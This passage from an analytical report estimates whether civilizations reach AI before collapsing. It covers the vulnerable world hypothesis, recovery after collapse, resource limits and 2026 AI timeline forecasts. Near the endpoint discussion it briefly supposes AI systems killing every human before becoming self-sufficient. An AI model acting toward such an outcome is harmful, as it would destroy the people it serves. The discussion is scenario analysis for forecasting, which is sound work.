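The bottom rows best support the pessimists. If all 180,000 experienced authors had the power to end civilization, a one-in-13-million chance per person per year of doing so, deliberately or by accident, would be enough to stop half of civilizations within fifty years. Sotos suspects that holding this chance, P, below one in a billion may be impossible, "given human nature". Nobody knows how to measure P, but if a million people have the means, raising it from one in a billion to one in 100 million (an EP of 1% a year) cuts the share of civilizations that survive 250 years from 78% to 8%.

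### Does every civilization face this danger?

The model applies to other planets only if civilizations there develop similar technology. Sotos argues that they will. Any intelligent species must have evolved, evolution requires some way of passing on biological information, and no such process is perfect. Every such species will therefore have something like genetic disease and will want to cure it. The knowledge needed to repair a genetic process also makes it easier to damage. By then, medicine will probably have made the population large and dense, with everyone still on one planet, which would help an epidemic spread.

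This is a better argument for a universal danger than von Hoerner's appeal to an inherited love of fighting, because it assumes only that civilizations want to be healthy. It shows that the technology is likely, but not that E becomes large. A civilization might keep the dangerous techniques in a few closely watched laboratories, or the techniques might be too difficult for anyone outside a large state programme.

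The other uncertainty is defence, which could lower E to zero because E counts only the actors who could succeed against existing defences. Sotos doubts that E would stay at zero. A defender has to detect the disease and then develop, manufacture and distribute a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the outbreak takes hold. Each new kind of attack may need its own defence, so if biology allows a million kinds and each takes a year to counter, the danger lasts a million years. An attack also need not be very deadly, because a crowded planet depends on infrastructure that could fail when enough people are ill or afraid.

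To stop most civilizations from reaching AI, the danger only has to outpace defence for a few decades, which is easier to believe than a million years. But the risk then has less time to add up, so P has to be correspondingly higher.

Several of Sotos's simplifications make the outlook too bleak. In the model, every attempt succeeds, and the first one ends civilization. If only one attempt in ten ended civilization, EP would fall tenfold, and with a million actors and a P of one in 100 million, 78% of civilizations would survive 250 years instead of 8%. Other simplifications make the outlook too hopeful. E stays constant, although it could grow every year, and every actor has the same P, although a few might be far more dangerous than the rest.

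### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Von Hoerner worried about governments and Sotos about individuals, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom covered both in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default devastates the civilization that discovers it. The hypothesis is that a civilization that keeps developing technology will at some point reach capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it has first made large changes to how it governs itself.

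Bostrom imagines a world where physics made nuclear weapons easy to build. In ours, a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a large industrial effort can produce. If a person could have made one at home from glass, metal and a battery, cities might not have lasted long after the discovery. Nobody knew beforehand how hard the weapons would be to make.

The hypothesis applies to a civilization under three conditions:

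1. Its states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
2. It has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, such as arms races.
3. Its members have a wide range of motives, and at least a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

In Sotos's terms, a black ball can suddenly raise E from two to millions. The first condition means that no police force can lower P, the second allows von Hoerner's arms race to continue from one generation of weapons to the next, and the third keeps P above zero.

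This general version is harder to dismiss than a forecast about one weapon, because showing that engineered diseases are easy to contain would rule out only one danger, and others may remain. If inventions that immediately destroy a civilization turned up at random, an average of one every 360 years per civilization would be enough to end half of civilizations within 250 years.

Because the hypothesis is only that a black ball will come "at some point", it would be true even if the first one came ten thousand years after AI. It therefore supports collapse before AI only with a further claim about timing. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is also fairly low. The death of 15% of the population would qualify, as would a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasted over a decade. A society could suffer either, recover within a century and go on to build AI.

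In a published response, *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim argued that a civilization might collapse without drawing a black ball. As its systems grow more complex and interdependent, it may become so fragile that an accumulation of ordinary failures brings it down. This would broaden the pessimists' case to include civilizations with no terrorists or dangerous inventions. It would also make the case harder to quantify, since fragility has no obvious counterpart to E and P. Bostrom's main remedies, stronger policing and stronger global government, would do less to prevent this kind of collapse.

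Those remedies could also stop a civilization from reaching AI. A civilization that bans dangerous research in time, including computing research, avoids collapse but never builds AI. Von Hoerner thought that a planet could survive its crises only under a strong world government that valued stability above progress, and that its citizens might then stagnate permanently. In a 1979 interview with the magazine *Cosmic Search*, he said that civilizations might either blow themselves up or stagnate, with little in between. He could not see why this should hold in a billion cases without an exception. A few exceptions could fill the galaxy with signals, but they would not make AI the usual outcome.

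## The case that collapse is common but rarely final

Von Hoerner and Sotos stop counting at a civilization's first fatal catastrophe. If some people survive it and their descendants industrialize again, the planet gets another attempt at AI, and perhaps a third if the second fails. In that case, a planet fails to reach AI only if a collapse is permanent.

Dick relied on this idea when he argued that nuclear war would not end civilization. He thought some part of the world would survive well enough that people would not have to restart technology, let alone culture "from the cave". He gave no calculation, and he called the research on nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause) controversial. A later study, which Blanco and colleagues cite, found that climate disruption after a nuclear war could bring famine to more than five billion people. Even that would leave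 a few billion others, so Dick could still be right about survivors, but it is harder to judge whether they could keep an industrial economy running.

Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022), in *The Case for Technosignatures*, apply the same reasoning to a planet's whole future. Earth may stay habitable for up to another billion years, and a recovery that took 100,000 years would take up a ten-thousandth of that. Repeated catastrophes would therefore reduce the share of time a planet has working technology, but would not limit how long it keeps producing it. Even if a technological species went extinct, another could eventually build a technological society, because intelligence, tool use, communication and social behaviour are all common among animals.

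This shows that a planet has time for many attempts, though they may not happen. Wright and colleagues accept that a catastrophe could destroy so much knowledge and infrastructure that large-scale technology would never return.

### Adding up the attempts

Let S be the chance that a single attempt reaches AI, and r the chance that another attempt follows a failed one. The first attempt succeeds with probability S. For the second to succeed, the first must fail (1 − S), a new society must industrialize (r), and that society must reach AI (S). Multiplying these gives S(1 − S)r. Each further attempt brings in another factor of (1 − S)r, so the chance that a planet ever reaches AI is

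S + S(1 − S)r + S[(1 − S)r]² + … = S / (1 − (1 − S)r)

If the risk of collapse is 1% a year and the interval is 250 years, the chance that an attempt reaches AI, S, is 0.08. If the chance of recovering from each collapse, r, is 0.9, then (1 − S)r is 0.828. The share of planets that eventually reach AI is then 0.08 / 0.172, or about 47%, even though 92% of attempts end in collapse.

The rows below use the values of S that go with yearly risks of 1%, 0.5% and 0.3% over 250 years.

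| Chance that one attempt succeeds (S) | No second attempt | r = 50% | r = 90% | r = 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | 15% | 47% | 74% |
| 29% | 29% | 45% | 80% | 93% |
| 47% | 47% | 64% | 90% | 97% |

If civilizations have a 90% chance of recovering from each collapse (r = 90%), the break-even risk for a 250-year interval rises from 0.28% to 0.96% a year. Most of the published collapse rates are below that.

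These percentages are shares of planets, though. When S is 8% and r is 90%, the average planet makes 5.8 attempts, and 92% of attempts fail. Someone who counts every industrial society as a separate civilization would conclude that nearly all collapse before they reach AI. So supporters of this view can agree with the pessimists about any single society and still expect AI on about half of planets.

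The formula assumes that S and r stay the same however many times a planet has failed. If r starts at 90% and drops by ten percentage points after each collapse, the total falls from 47% to 26%. A decline in S lowers the total more. If r stays at 90% but S halves with each attempt, from 8% to 4% to 2% and so on, the total is 14%. Guaranteed rebuilding, with r at 100%, would raise that only to 15%.

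S could also improve. A second society with its predecessor's books might get from factories to AI in half the time. If every later attempt took 125 years at the same risk of 1% a year, the total would be about three quarters. But the books would also describe weapons, and if a species failed because of an inherited urge to fight, as von Hoerner feared, its survivors would probably have the same urge.

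### A thousand simulated years

The simulation by Blanco and colleagues (April 2026) follows collapse and recovery year by year for a thousand years. While a society is active, its technology grows and its resources shrink by fixed amounts each year. It collapses if its resources run out or an outside shock hits. It then loses some of its technology, lies dormant for a set period, and restarts with a share of its original resources, called the recovery fraction.

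The table lists the settings for all ten scenarios. The last two columns show the resource stock divided by the yearly depletion, which is the longest a society could stay active before running out.

| Scenario | Yearly risk of a shock | Years dormant | Recovery fraction | Longest first active period (years) | Longest later active period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 0 | 100 | 0.10 | 240 | 24 |
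| Wild West | 0.1% | 70 | 0.10 | 467 | 47 |
| Big Brother is Watching | 0.3% | 40 | 0.15 | 333 | 50 |
| Restoration | 0.1% | 60 | 0.20 | 267 | 53 |
| Ouroboros | 0 | 70 | 0.35 | 615 | 215 |
| Deus Ex Machina | 0 | 70 | 0.35 | 692 | 242 |
| Sword of Damocles | 0.5% | 50 | 0.25 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Transhumanism | 0.05% | 20 | 0.80 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Golden Age | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | No limit | No limit |
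| Out of Eden | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | No limit | No limit |

Blanco and colleagues ran each scenario 200 times with small random variations. Golden Age and Out of Eden never collapsed, and Transhumanism avoided collapse in about two thirds of runs. The other seven collapsed in every run. Societies were active for anywhere from 38% of the thousand years, in Living with the Land, to 100%, in the two scenarios that never collapsed. Ouroboros collapsed about twice per run but was active 87% of the time, while Restoration collapsed seven or eight times per run and was active 57% of the time.

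Blanco and colleagues then varied one setting at a time in the seven scenarios that always collapsed. The depletion rate and the recovery fraction made the most difference in all of them except Sword of Damocles, where outside shocks mattered more. Near certain thresholds, a small change in either setting could turn a mostly dormant society into a mostly active one.

The simulation cannot test whether collapse is rarely final, even though its results appear to support that view. Its rules restart every collapsed society after the dormant period, which amounts to setting r at 100%. The other settings are assumptions too, and Blanco and colleagues state that those for collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation".

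The simulation also does not measure whether societies reach AI. Blanco and colleagues count a society as active if it has any resources left, whatever its technology can do, and they leave out the emergence of postbiological intelligence. The share of technology that survives a collapse has almost no effect on their results, but it would matter a great deal in a model of progress towards AI.

Their settings show how S could fall after the first attempt. In Living with the Land, technology starts at a level of 1 and reaches 2.44 after 240 years, when the resources run out. The collapse cuts it to 0.49, and the society then has only 24 active years before the next collapse, enough to raise the level to 0.63. By the same arithmetic, technology never regains its first peak in any of the first six scenarios in the table. A society like this that had not built AI before its first collapse would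 never build it, however often it recovered.

### Spent fuel and scrap metal

On a real planet, a low recovery fraction could mean that the first industrial society had burned the easiest fuel to reach. Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilization, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people have already extracted the easily accessible oil. Wright and colleagues concede in a footnote that a later society could struggle if it arose before the planet had time to replace what an earlier one used.

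The main problem is heat. Metal, glass, concrete and artificial fertiliser all need high temperatures, which today come mostly from fossil fuels. Dartnell asked in an essay for the magazine *Aeon* whether a society could industrialize without them, and his answer, quoted in Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult." According to Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal*, Britain's iron output grew from about 2,500 tonnes a year in the early 1700s to 2.5 million by 1850, which would have been impossible without coal.

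Metal ores are less of a worry, because using a metal doesn't destroy it. In the interview, Dartnell pointed out that people could smelt the corroded frame of a skyscraper after a thousand years, with the same methods their ancestors used on ore. Ruins might be a better source than the original mines. But smelting takes heat, so the scrap is only useful to a society that has enough fuel.

A civilization recovering from Earth's first collapse may find coal easily. Dartnell notes that much coal remains near the surface in places such as China and Russia. Luisa Rodriguez, who drafted a study of recovery in 2019 and 2020 under Dartnell's supervision, gives the example of the North Antelope Rochelle surface mine in the United States, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Rodriguez thinks there may be enough resources to rebuild once or even a few times,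 but doubts that they would last through many collapses. If each attempt has an 8% chance of reaching AI (S) and each collapse has a 90% chance of being followed by recovery (r), 47% of planets reach AI when attempts are unlimited, but only 20% do when resources allow three.

Wood is the main alternative to fossil fuels. *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* describes Dartnell's example of Brazil, which already makes pig iron in blast furnaces that burn charcoal from fast-growing eucalyptus. Solar panels are less promising, since old ones would wear out and making new ones requires much the same processes as making computer chips. In a passage reposted on the blog Subrealism (2016), Dartnell favors parts of Scandinavia or Canada with both fast rivers for electricity and large forests for heat. This could work only for a fairly small population.

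A society like that might industrialize and still take much longer to reach AI. Dartnell, quoted in Slashdot's *Can Civilization Reboot Without Fossil Fuels?*, concluded that slow progress on renewable electricity and wood "might be possible after all. Then again, it might not." If scarce energy stretched the interval from 250 to 500 years, S would fall from 47% to 22% at an annual risk of 0.3%, and from 8% to under 1% at an annual risk of 1%. Slower progress might also delay the most dangerous weapons, which would offset part of the fall in S.

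Some economic historians think coal's role in the Industrial Revolution is overstated. In *Coal Is the Wrong Materialism* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Gregory Clark argued that coal shaped the later Industrial Revolution but did not create it. The Dutch could have bought coal from north-east England, whose coalfields were as close to Amsterdam as to London, yet they did not industrialize first. This is good evidence that cheap coal was not enough to start an industrial revolution, but much weaker evidence that growth could continue without coal.

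Knowledge is the best thing survivors would inherit. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries worldwide, some 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books in those regions could last for centuries. Germ theory alone would spare a new society much of the disease that held earlier ones back, and Dartnell thinks the Romans could have built a microscope if someone had told them how.

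However, Dartnell considers existing libraries badly organised for the purpose, because they explain how an advanced society does things now and leave out most of the steps between a bare field and a factory. Surviving examples are not always enough either. Rodriguez points out that people mostly lost the ability to build in concrete and did not recover it until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing in Rome.

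Other planets may have had more coal than Earth, or none. The timing of a collapse also matters, because a society that fell in its steam age would leave plenty of fuel but few useful books, while one that fell just before AI would leave many useful books but little fuel.

### Putting a number on recovery

Industrialization arose independently only once on Earth, while farming did so in many places. This could mean that industrialization takes rare luck. ACOUP's *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* (2022) attributes the difference partly to trade and travel, which connected the world of the 1700s so closely that industry spread from its first home before anyone else could invent it. Rodriguez makes the same argument and adds that some historians think Rome and Song China came close to industrializing. A single case is therefore weak evidence on whether industrialization takes rare luck.

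Rodriguez still tried to estimate the recovery time in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, the 2022 publication of her draft. She assumed that a catastrophe sent survivors back to hunting and gathering, and that farming returned quickly. She guessed that an industrial revolution would then take about 10,000 years on average if history were starting afresh, or 90,000 years if Britain's had been due to luck.

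She then estimated how much faster it would go with the help of what survivors inherited:

| Factor | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery roughly 3 to 90 times as fast. Recovery would then take 100 to 3,700 years on her main assumption and 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic one. Most of the gain comes from institutions and values, the factor she called "very speculative". Without it, the range would be about 0.5 to 9 times, so a second industrial revolution could take longer to arrive than the first.

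Rodriguez estimated the odds of recovery by comparing these times with the annual risk of natural extinction. The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests that this risk is below 1 in 870,000, which gave a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery. With the looser limit of 1 in 14,000 and her pessimistic timings, the chance was 32% to 93%.

The high figures, including the 97%, are less reassuring than they look because they give the chance that survivors would have time to rebuild, assuming they could. Her results match the formula θ / (θ + μ), where θ is the rate of recovery and μ is the rate of natural extinction. This formula assumes that a species always recovers if it lasts long enough, so it leaves out the possibility of a society that survives for a million years but never finds enough fuel.

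When Rodriguez published the draft, she labelled it outdated and wrote that she now thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely. Her main reason was that extreme global warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and that temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

Recovery in this sense also falls well short of AI. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as regaining the level of technology at which a civilization can cause its own collapse. An estimate of recovery can therefore supply r, but the rebuilt society still has to survive the dangerous stage at which the first one collapsed.

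The philosopher William MacAskill gave rougher odds of recovery in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), about 95% with accessible coal and 90% without it. If the yearly risk of collapse is 0.5%, most planets reach AI either way, 89% with coal and 80% without. At 1% a year, the shares fall to 63% and 47%, so whether most planets reach AI could depend on how much coal the first society left in the ground.

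## How long the interval is and what ends it

Most of the odds so far are based on the assumption that a civilization needs 250 years to get from its first factories to AI. On Earth the interval could be as short as 81 years or longer than 300, depending on which event marks its start and which kind of AI marks its end.

### Where the clock starts

Britain began to industrialize around 1760. Inventors sent the first radio messages in the 1890s. In 1945 the United States exploded the first atomic bombs, and engineers there completed ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. The table gives the number of years from each date to 2026, as if AI arrived this year.

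| Start | Years to 2026 | Break-even yearly risk | Survive at 0.3% a year | Survive at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrialization, about 1760 | 266 | 0.26% | 45% | 7% |
| Radio, about 1895 | 131 | 0.53% | 67% | 27% |
| Nuclear weapons and computers, 1945 | 81 | 0.86% | 78% | 44% |

At 1% a year, then, 81 years leave 44% of civilizations, while the round figure of 250 years leaves 8%.

The interval should cover the same years as the estimate of annual risk. A civilization in its steam age has no means of destroying itself, so those years lengthen the interval but add very little danger. If the risk of collapse was zero until 1945 and has been 1% a year since, the cumulative hazard is 0.81 and 44% of civilizations survive. Averaging that hazard over all 266 years since 1760 gives 0.3% a year and the same survival rate. Applying the 1% rate from the nuclear age to every year since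 1760 would wrongly reduce survival to 7%.

Each danger can be counted from its own start date. If nuclear weapons had carried a risk of 0.5% a year since 1945, and engineered disease another 0.5% since about 1975, the cumulative hazard would be 0.66 and 52% of civilizations would survive. A danger that builds up from the first factories, such as running out of fuel, should be counted from 1760. Radio signals are not a danger, but astronomers hope to detect them. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* dates Earth's regular radio emissions into space to about the 1940s, so counting from the first detectable signals gives an interval close to the one for nuclear weapons.

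### What counts as arrival

Nobody directly measures whether machines can continue technological development without their makers. Companies and forecasters look instead at whether AI does much of AI research, matches people across occupations, or could keep an industrial base running alone.

The most detailed figures on AI research come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) rates the company's own work on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and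 sorted them into 378 narrow types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI did.

By these ratings, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

A company's own model may misjudge its importance, but METR, an independent evaluator, also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.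 Including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4 times. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

Choosing what to work on is harder to score than writing code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude and a human researcher each picked the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. AI therefore already does much of the research at one leading company, though people still supervise all of it.

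*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, includes a milestone for coding alone, called the "Automated Coder". An Automated Coder exists once the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A company could reach that point while its AI still failed without engineers, because the definition depends only on which loss would be worse for the company.

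*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives the strictest definition of AI that matches people across occupations. It counts a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets a lower bar for what he calls "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people can typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. In late 2026 Legg still treats even minimal AGI as a future event.

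In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed the most demanding endpoint, a self-sufficient AI population. If every human died suddenly, the machines would have to keep the power stations running, repair their buildings, mine quartz, turn it into chips, and keep making more copies of themselves. Eventually they would also need new science, when a fuel or raw material ran short. This endpoint depends on deployment as well as ability, so AI that could run a power station doesn't count if people still run all the power stations.

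Cotra wrote that AI systems clearly lacked the abilities this would take. Physical work is the most obvious gap. In the 2026 discussion *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee agreed that companies were already building humanoid robots, but that these were not yet very useful. Cotra estimated their number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

Only Cotra's endpoint fully meets the definition of AI arrival. An AI that does all of Anthropic's research still runs on chips that people make and electricity that people supply. If a nuclear war destroyed the grid in 2030, both that AI and technological development would stop. A looser endpoint is enough for someone who only wants to know whether civilizations ever build a thinking machine, but it ends the interval while the civilization's wars and epidemics can still destroy what it has built.

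The choice of endpoint also determines how to classify a disaster caused by AI. Cotra points out that AIs that killed every human before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. Under the strict endpoint, this would be a collapse before reaching AI, while under a looser one, the civilization would have reached AI before it collapsed.

### Forecasts for the years that remain

According to Digg, Legg said on 25 November 2026 that minimal AGI was more likely than not before 2028, with a provisional estimate of 65%. In an earlier interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, reported by The Decoder, he said full AGI would follow three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI came at the end of 2027, full AGI would come between 2030 and 2033. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, who co-founded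 DeepMind with Legg, expects AGI within two to three years.

The panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AGI much later. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, said 2047. After accounting for the 20% chance of no AGI this century, the experts' overall chance of AGI is about 40% by 2050 and passes 50% in the late 2050s.

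The gap comes partly from the institute's higher bar, but the panel has probably also been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the progress they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's forecast in the same proportion gives a range from 2028 to 2035.

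The panel's own answers support the same conclusion. Its median predictions were that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert between three and four hours. METR had already measured a model at three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years and could arrive within five. Timothy Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks there is less than a 10% chance that it arrives within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

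Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks software limits them more than hardware does, so better AI would make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals when cut, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot that breaks down every week would cost too much to run. Even with a good prototype, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of cheap, durable robots. As evidence, Lee cites how slowly delivery robots and driverless cars spread after they worked.

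Lee also asks how long it would take to restart the world's chip factories if all their workers disappeared and only the machines and textbooks remained. It might take decades, because much of what the workers know isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by experiment. The profit motive is a good reason to expect automated chip factories, but a weaker reason to expect automation of every mine and repair job they depend on.

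A partial version could come much sooner. Lee accepts that AI might be able to run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace those people. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are scattered across the world.

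The table applies the forecasts to a civilization that follows Earth's timetable, counting risk from 1945.

| Endpoint | Year | Years since 1945 | Survive at 0.3% a year | Survive at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI, Legg | 2027 | 82 | 78% | 44% |
| Self-sufficient AI, Cotra | 2036 | 91 | 76% | 40% |
| AGI, median expert on the panel | 2050 | 105 | 73% | 35% |
| Self-sufficient AI, Lee | 2076 | 131 | 67% | 27% |

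The end date matters less than the start date. If the risk of collapse is 1% a year, moving the end from 2027 to 2076 lowers the share of civilizations that survive from 44% to 27%, while moving the start from 1945 back to 1760 lowers it from 44% to 7%. For Earth, only the years still to come matter. At the same risk, it has a 90% chance of lasting until 2036 and a 61% chance of lasting until 2076.

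### When the length is uncertain

These figures treat the interval as a fixed number of years. Suppose instead that AI arrives with a constant yearly chance, after a mean wait of τ years. The earlier formula for a race between two constant rates, θ / (θ + μ), then applies, with 1/τ for AI and h for collapse, and the chance that AI comes first simplifies to

1 / (1 + hτ)

If the wait for AI varies around a mean of 250 years and the annual risk of collapse is 0.1% (hτ = 0.25), 80% of civilizations reach AI, compared with 78% if the wait is always 250 years. At an annual risk of 1% (hτ = 2.5), 29% reach AI with a variable wait and 8% with a fixed one.

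Variation in the time civilizations need to reach AI raises their average chance of getting there, because a shorter wait adds more to the chance than an equally longer wait takes away. If the risk of collapse is 1% a year, a civilization that needs 125 years has a 28% chance and one that needs 375 has a 2% chance. Their average is 15%, nearly twice the 8% for a civilization that needs exactly 250. At 0.1% a year, the survival curve is almost straight over this range, so the gain nearly disappears.

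Assuming that AI has the same chance of arriving every year exaggerates how much the wait varies between civilizations, though. With a mean wait of 250 years, one civilization in ten would go from its first factories to AI in 26 years or less. If AI instead requires k steps in sequence, each with a mean wait of τ/k, the chance of reaching it before collapse becomes 1 / (1 + hτ/k)^k.

| Steps to AI | hτ = 0.25 | hτ = 2.5 |
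|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 29% |
| 2 | 79% | 20% |
| 5 | 78% | 13% |
| 10 | 78% | 11% |
| Fixed interval | 78% | 8% |

So an uncertain length rescues few civilizations where the risk is high, and makes almost no difference where it is low.

Philipp Spahn and Elmar Teufl use constant rates of this kind in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, published in November 2026. In their model, a planet moves between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which it can send and receive signals. The time spent in each stage is random, with a standard deviation equal to its mean. When a planet leaves the intelligent stage, it falls back to primitive life with probability β and otherwise advances. In their example β is 0.1, so 90% of planets leaving that stage advance. This is the same competition between two rates, with 1 − β in place of 1 / (1 + hτ).

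The model has no AI stage, but one can be added. Spahn and Teufl give the Space Age a mean length of 1,000 years in their main example and 100 years in a more pessimistic one, or a yearly risk of ending of 0.1% and 1%. If AI takes a mean of 100 years to arrive once the Space Age begins, it comes first 91% of the time in the main example and 50% in the more pessimistic one.

These shares are only as reliable as the assumed lengths they use, which Spahn and Teufl describe as largely arbitrary. In their random trials, the mean Space Age ranges from 10 to 10,000 years. With the same 100-year wait for AI, the shares would range from 9% to 99%. A Space Age can also end because a society stops paying for radio telescopes, which would not prevent it from building AI.

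### From one planet to others

One planet is weak evidence about an average. If Earth is a fair sample, AI arrives now, and the interval elsewhere varies like the wait for a single random event, then Earth's 266 years would be unsurprising for any mean between about 90 and 5,200 years. With a shorter mean, a wait at least as long as Earth's would have less than a 5% chance, and with a longer mean, the same is true of a wait no longer than Earth's. At a 0.3% annual risk of collapse, about 79% of civilizations would reach AI if the mean were 90 years, and about 6% if it were 5,200.

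If AI takes ten steps of equal average length, the range for the mean interval narrows to between 170 and 490 years, and the share of civilizations that get through to between 61% and 25%, so the answer could still be yes or no. If the interval starts with nuclear weapons instead, Earth's 81 years would fit a mean of about 50 to 150 years. At the same yearly risk, between 86% and 65% would then get through, a majority across the whole range. As with Shostak's figures, this result depends on the years before the bomb being nearly safe and on the bomb and the computer arriving close together. A civilization that built the bomb a century before the computer would face a much longer dangerous period.

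The pace of invention could also differ. Garrett models technology as growing exponentially, so the time it takes to get from one level to another is the number of doublings between them multiplied by the doubling time. A millionfold improvement takes about 20 doublings. This would take 2,000 years at one doubling every 100 years, which Garrett uses for slow, pre-industrial growth. It would take 500 years at 25 years per doubling, his figure for the later twentieth century, and 100 years at five years per doubling.

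Garrett calculated how long astronomers could detect a civilization before it moved on to technologies they don't recognise. The same arithmetic shows how the pace of technological progress affects the time a civilization takes to reach AI. If Earth's technology has doubled every 25 years since 1945, it has doubled a little over three times. The table shows how long other civilizations would need to make the same progress, and how many would survive if their yearly risk of collapse were the same at every pace.

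| Doubling time | Years from the bomb to AI | Survive at 0.3% a year | Survive at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 324 | 38% | 4% |
| 25 years | 81 | 78% | 44% |
| 5 years | 16 | 95% | 85% |

At 0.3% a year, a civilization at Earth's pace will probably reach AI and one at a quarter of that pace probably won't. Garrett expects growth rates to vary widely across the galaxy because biology and culture differ and some societies may choose to limit development. The doubling times are rough. The two slower ones come from Buckminster Fuller's estimates of how fast human knowledge was growing, and there is no agreed unit for measuring knowledge.

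Steady exponential growth is also a simplification. Garrett notes that a single technology usually grows fast and then levels off, but argues that a civilization's technological level can keep rising because new technologies replace the exhausted ones. He allows that a moratorium or a natural disaster could still cause a plateau. A century's pause between the bomb and AI would cut the share of civilizations that survive to reach AI by about a quarter if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and by nearly two thirds if it is 1%, unless whatever caused the pause also made the civilization safer. If progress stalls permanently before AI, the civilization never reaches it, however low its yearly risk.

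## How high the yearly risk has been on Earth

So far this report has assumed a round number for the yearly risk, usually 0.3% or 1%. Evidence from Earth can narrow it down a little. The result can then be compared with the break-even risks, which are 0.28% a year for a 250-year interval and 0.86% a year if the danger began with nuclear weapons in 1945 and AI arrives this year.

Industrial civilization has never collapsed, so researchers can't calculate a yearly risk from past collapses. They have instead estimated how likely nuclear wars, pandemics and other disasters are, but a civilization could survive many of those with its technology intact.

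### From catastrophe to collapse

A catastrophe kills a very large number of people, but it may not cause a collapse, and a collapse may not be terminal. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, one such war in ten causes a collapse, and one of those collapses in ten is terminal.

| Event | Yearly chance | Chance of avoiding it for 250 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1% | 8% |
| Collapse that halts technology | 0.1% | 78% |
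| Terminal collapse | 0.01% | 98% |

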